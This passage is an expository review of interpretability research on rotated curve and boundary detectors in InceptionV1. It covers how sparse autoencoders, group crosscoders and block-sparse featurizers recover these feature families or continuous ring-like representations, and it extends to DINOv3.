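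They then showed the same drawn curves to the artificial and natural detectors. The artificial detectors responded approximately as the natural ones did over a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the proposed arrangement is enough to detect curves at different angles, which pictures of weights cannot establish.

The trained network may not work only in this way. The handwritten detectors are less robust to colour and texture than the natural ones, so the natural weights must do something more. Olah and colleagues acknowledge in *Zoom In* that the curve detectors have many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. These weights could matter more in photographs, where many of detector 379's weaker responses were to something other than a clean curve.

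### A network forced to have 16 rotations

The handwritten network tests whether the rule is enough to produce curve detectors. Olah and colleagues trained a network with 16 forced rotations, which tests whether training produces similar features when the rule is enforced. It learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary, divot and fur detectors, although they called its accuracy "abysmal".

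The match was not guaranteed, since different features might have been more useful in a network that automatically gets 16 copies of every oriented feature. The low accuracy does not invalidate the result, because early layers can learn good features even when later layers use them badly.

Still, the evidence is modest. The researchers made the comparison by eye and did not count the families that failed to appear. They had also found curve detectors in every vision model they had examined carefully, so finding them in one more network trained on the same photographs is not very surprising. The fur and divot detectors are more informative because they are less obvious features. A comparison with an ordinary network of similar size and equally poor accuracy would have shown how much of the resemblance depends on the weight rule.

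## Finding families of rotated features automatically

Olah and colleagues found the families in InceptionV1 by examining neurons one at a time. This approach misses any feature that the network represents with a combination of neurons. Such combinations, which researchers call superposition, let a layer represent more features than it has neurons.

Suppose that curves bending left activate neurons 1 and 2 equally, curves bending right activate neurons 1 and 3 equally, neuron 2 also helps to represent fur, and neuron 3 also helps to represent corners. Then none of the three neurons is a clean curve detector, and neuron 1 seems to respond to two unrelated orientations. But the layer still represents the two curves in different directions, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$.

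A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions. It approximates the activations $x$ at one grid position as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(x)=\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+c_i),$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is present. There are usually several times as many features as neurons. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$, which favours descriptions that use few features. In the example, describing the left-bending curve with the single direction $(1,1,0)$ incurs a penalty of $\sqrt2\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$. Describing it with separate directions for neurons 1 and 2 incurs $2\lambda$, so the penalty favours the combined direction.

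### The missing curve detectors

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the same five early layers of InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues had catalogued. The training data were 5 billion activations from ImageNet photographs. For mixed3b, the layer with the ten curve neurons, Gorton used only the parallel branch with 5 by 5 filters, because the curve neurons are concentrated there. The autoencoder for this branch had eight times as many features as the branch has neurons.

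To identify what a feature detects, Gorton looked at images optimised to activate it and at photographs from ten levels of activation. Looking only at the strongest responses can make a feature seem more specific than it is. Gorton also ran the drawn-curve test from *Curve Detectors* (2020) on the curve features. Some closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations between those the neurons detect.

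Gorton says the new features fill "several gaps", but does not give the total number of new detectors or list their orientations, and the plots show only some of the detectors. Neurons and features were tested on the same drawings, which makes the comparison fair. The drawings do not show whether later layers use the new features, and Gorton describes the work as a very early report, without a systematic defence of how typical the examples are.

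The autoencoder also split some neurons that had made the families irregular. It separated a boundary detector that preferred fur on one side into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. It split a neuron that responded to curves at two very different orientations into mainly three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both.

Gorton suspected this last feature was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ increased, the feature's maximum activation fell, while those of the two single-curve features rose. A larger penalty favours such a split only if other neurons distinguish the two curves, so the trend supports Gorton's view that the layer represents them separately. It also shows that the list of features depends on $\lambda$.

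Gorton assumed that each feature stayed within one branch, but in a later autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b, many features spread across several. Curve features were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weights in the 5 by 5 branch. The features found earlier remain valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch is likely to miss others.

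### Group crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of features without indicating which ones are rotated copies of each other. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, builds that information into the training. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to reconstruct several sets of activations, usually from different layers or different networks. In a group crosscoder, the sets come from transformed versions of the same image:

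1. Take a photograph and choose ten positions in the grid of mixed3b, favouring strong activations and staying inside a circle to avoid the edges.
2. Rotate the photograph to 16 angles, 22.5 degrees apart, and make a mirrored copy of each. Together these give 32 versions, including the original.
3. In each version, find where the chosen position has moved and record the activations there. This gives 32 blocks of activations for one point in the scene.
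4. Let the encoder compute the features from the block for the original photograph alone.
5. Let the decoder predict all 32 blocks from those features, and train both on the prediction error plus a sparsity penalty.

Following the point removes the spatial part of $M_g$. If the layer is equivariant, the block for transformation $g$ is $\rho(g)F(p)$, where $F(p)$ is the original block, so the decoder has to learn only the channel part. As with the fitted maps, the prediction can be accurate only if the original image's features contain the necessary information about its rotated copies. Gorton does not report the prediction error, so we cannot compare the method's accuracy with that of a fitted $M_g$.

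Each feature has a decoder vector made of 32 blocks, each with one number for each of mixed3b's 480 neurons, for a total of 15,360 numbers. For an arch feature, one block describes the layer's response to an arch, the next its response to an arch turned by 22.5 degrees, and so on around the circle. A feature for arches turned by 45 degrees should have the same blocks, starting two places further along. Rotating a feature therefore means shifting its blocks in a circle, without changing the order of the numbers inside them.

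To decide whether features $i$ and $j$ belong to the same family, Gorton tries every shift and reflection and keeps the best match:

$$S_{ij}=\max_{g}\;\cos\big(d_i,\;g(d_j)\big).$$

A small example has only quarter turns and four neurons, one per orientation. The blocks of an arch feature are $e_1,e_2,e_3,e_4$, where $e_k$ means that only neuron $k$ responds. The blocks of the feature for opening brackets are $e_2,e_3,e_4,e_1$. The cosine between the two vectors is 0, but it becomes 1 after one vector is shifted by one block.

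(The printed rule for reflections swaps the rotated and mirrored halves and then reverses only one of them. Applying it twice does not restore the original order, as a reflection should. If the code follows the printed rule, the scores for mirrored features are unreliable, but those for rotated ones are unaffected.)

### Telling a line from a curve

Comparing the blocks of one feature with each other reveals the angle after which its pattern repeats. In an idealised layer where different orientations activate entirely different neurons, the cosines between the original block and the rotated ones would be:

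| Pattern | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Line | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hatch texture | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Gorton plots these similarities for three features of decreasing curvature. The blocks of the curve features match again only after a full turn, while those of a line feature also match after 180 degrees. This agrees with the symmetries that Olah and colleagues worked out by hand. A test with quarter turns cannot distinguish a hatch detector from a circle detector. Gorton's method should be able to, because its 16 angles include 45 degrees, but Gorton does not show an example.

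To find whole families, Gorton used the scores $S_{ij}$ to place the features on a two-dimensional map with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar items close together. The features formed clusters that largely corresponded to the hand-made families, including one in which sharp curves gradually become corners. A similar map from an ordinary sparse autoencoder showed some order within families, but the boundaries between them were less clear.

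That comparison changes both the autoencoder's training and the similarity measure. The ordinary autoencoder's map uses plain cosine similarity, under which rotated copies need not lie close together. A fairer control would record how the ordinary features respond to all 32 versions of many images and then apply the same shifts. Gorton had developed this method earlier but leaves out its results, explaining that the long vectors are hard to analyse. The study also covers only one layer of one network, and Gorton judged the clusters by eye, without a score for how well they match the earlier families.

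### Separate detectors or one ring

A group crosscoder tests 16 rotations because someone chose 16. The layer itself might have a separate detector for each of a few orientations, or it might represent orientation continuously. In the simplest continuous arrangement, a curve at angle $\theta$ produces the activations

$$a(\theta)=\cos\theta\;u+\sin\theta\;v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are two perpendicular directions of equal length. As the curve turns, the activations move around a circle in a plane. Turning the image by any angle $\alpha$ rotates this plane by $\alpha$, with no need for sixteen copies or for steps of 22.5 degrees. A neuron can still prefer one angle $\theta_i$, because it can compute

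$$\cos(\theta-\theta_i)=\cos\theta_i\cos\theta+\sin\theta_i\sin\theta$$

from the same two coordinates. Sixteen such neurons would contain no more information about the angle than two suitable ones.

A sparse autoencoder cannot easily show whether curve features are separate or form a single ring, because it describes everything with separate directions. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points from a perfect circle. Autoencoders with more features divided the circle into shorter arcs, each with its own feature, and dozens of features could still reduce the loss slightly. An autoencoder may therefore find several curve features even when they form a single ring.

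The result changed when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if some curves were fainter than others. The loss then stopped improving at about two features per dimension, or four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic. They also trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on mixed3b and found that many features had a near-identical neighbour. These could be adjacent arcs of a ring or duplicates, which the penalty does little to prevent.

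Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that some features in the language model Llama 3.1 covered narrow parts of a continuous shape, others covered wide parts, and many overlapped. They propose regrouping the features by how often they are active together. Features that divide up the same shape tend not to be active together, so a strong negative relation can be as informative as a positive one. On synthetic data, this method recovered the correct groups. It might also find families of rotated features in a vision model without a list of rotations, but the evidence so far comes from synthetic data and language.

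### One block for all the curves

The block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues replace each direction with a block of several directions. They keep the few blocks with the largest overall activity and set the rest to zero. Within an active block, every coordinate can take any value, positive or negative, whereas a rectifier would remove the negative half of $\cos\theta$. The length of a block's code measures how strongly the feature is present, and the position within the block describes which version of it is present.

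When they trained such a model on InceptionV1, a single block of 16 directions stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. The activations formed one connected loop. To find its shape, Fel and colleagues split the loop into harmonics: parts that go through one, two, three or more complete cycles while the curve turns once. A flat circle has only the first harmonic. These are the percentages of the variance in each:

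| Cycles per full turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat circle | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovered block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Raw response to the curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Separate detectors, rough model | 41.6 | 30.3 | 17.5 | 7.6 |

The cosine and sine of the angle are not enough to describe the raw response, because a plane holds less than half of its variance. The first three harmonics require six dimensions. When Fel and colleagues passed a pure first harmonic with added noise through the same block, the second and third harmonics held only 0.04% of the variance each, so noise did not produce the higher harmonics in the raw response.

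The last row comes from the earlier rough model of the curve neurons, in which responses fall in a straight line to 0 at 45 degrees from the preferred angle. The model's harmonics depend only on the shape of the tuning curve, not on the number or spacing of detectors. They closely match those of the raw response, so the higher harmonics are what one would expect from a family of ordinary, fairly narrow detectors. A continuous code also produces narrow tuning by adding harmonics. For example, $\cos\theta$ first reaches zero at 90 degrees, $\cos\theta+\cos2\theta$ at 60, and $\cos\theta+\cos2\theta+\cos3\theta$ at 45.

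Separate detectors and a ring are therefore largely two descriptions of the same activations. Fel and colleagues go further and call the existence of many detectors an artifact of the sparse autoencoder rather than a property of the network. That may be true of the autoencoder's features, because their number depends on its settings. It is less convincing for the neurons, because the network applies its rectifier to each neuron separately and each neuron responds to a limited range of angles.

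The continuous description makes rotation simpler. Turning the curve by $\alpha$ rotates the plane of the $n$th harmonic by $n\alpha$. Under a quarter turn, the first harmonic rotates by 90 degrees, the second changes sign and the fourth stays the same, which are the three kinds of behaviour that a matrix with $M^4=I$ allows. Ten evenly spaced detectors with identical tuning curves could represent the first four harmonics separately, and these account for about 94% of the variance in the raw response. A linear map could then approximate a turn by any angle quite well, even though a permutation works only for multiples of 36 degrees. InceptionV1's real detectors are unevenly spaced, which would make such a map more sensitive to noise.

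Fel and colleagues also suggest that the second harmonic explains the neurons that respond equally to a curve and its opposite. A neuron that received input only from this harmonic would respond this way, but they do not trace the weights to confirm it. They also measure the harmonics on isolated drawn curves, and do not test whether the same rotation of the block works for curves in photographs. Group crosscoders could help, because a Fourier transform across the 16 rotation blocks of a curve feature would measure its harmonics on photographs.

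### Curved features in newer vision models

Fel and colleagues applied the same method to the last layer of DINOv3, a large vision transformer trained without labels. They compared block sizes by the number of bits needed to describe the activations at a fixed accuracy. When the directions within each block had to be perpendicular, blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest bits. In a less constrained version, the best size was between one and three, where a block of size one is a single direction. They caution that the differences near the best size are small.

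The average block had a stable rank between two and four, even though 16 directions were available. Stable rank compares the total variation with the variation along the strongest direction, so it gives little weight to weaker directions. A low stable rank therefore does not mean that a feature is a simple circle or sphere. For example, the curve block in InceptionV1 needs at least six dimensions for its first three harmonics, but it would also have a stable rank between two and four if each harmonic spread evenly over its plane.

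On artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes, the block methods recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This test favours block methods because Fel and colleagues generated the data from the same assumptions that motivated the method. It still shows that a sparse autoencoder can miss a continuous shape known to be in the data.

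Some of the DINOv3 blocks vary in ways related to position or orientation. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, show one that responds to arches in viaducts and churches. Its coordinates change smoothly from the bottom of an arch to the top, where the edge runs in a different direction. Colour may have a similar structure: according to Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, image models represent colours on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. (Goodfire is an interpretability company, and its researchers also produced the work on block-sparse featurizers.)

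The arch block could represent the direction of the edge, the height within the arch, or both. Rotating the photographs would help tell these apart, since a sideways arch has its top at the side. Fel and colleagues report no such test for DINOv3. They did vary the direction of sunlight on twelve computer-generated objects. Regardless of the object, the strength of one block followed the scene's brightness and the strength of another followed the shadows.
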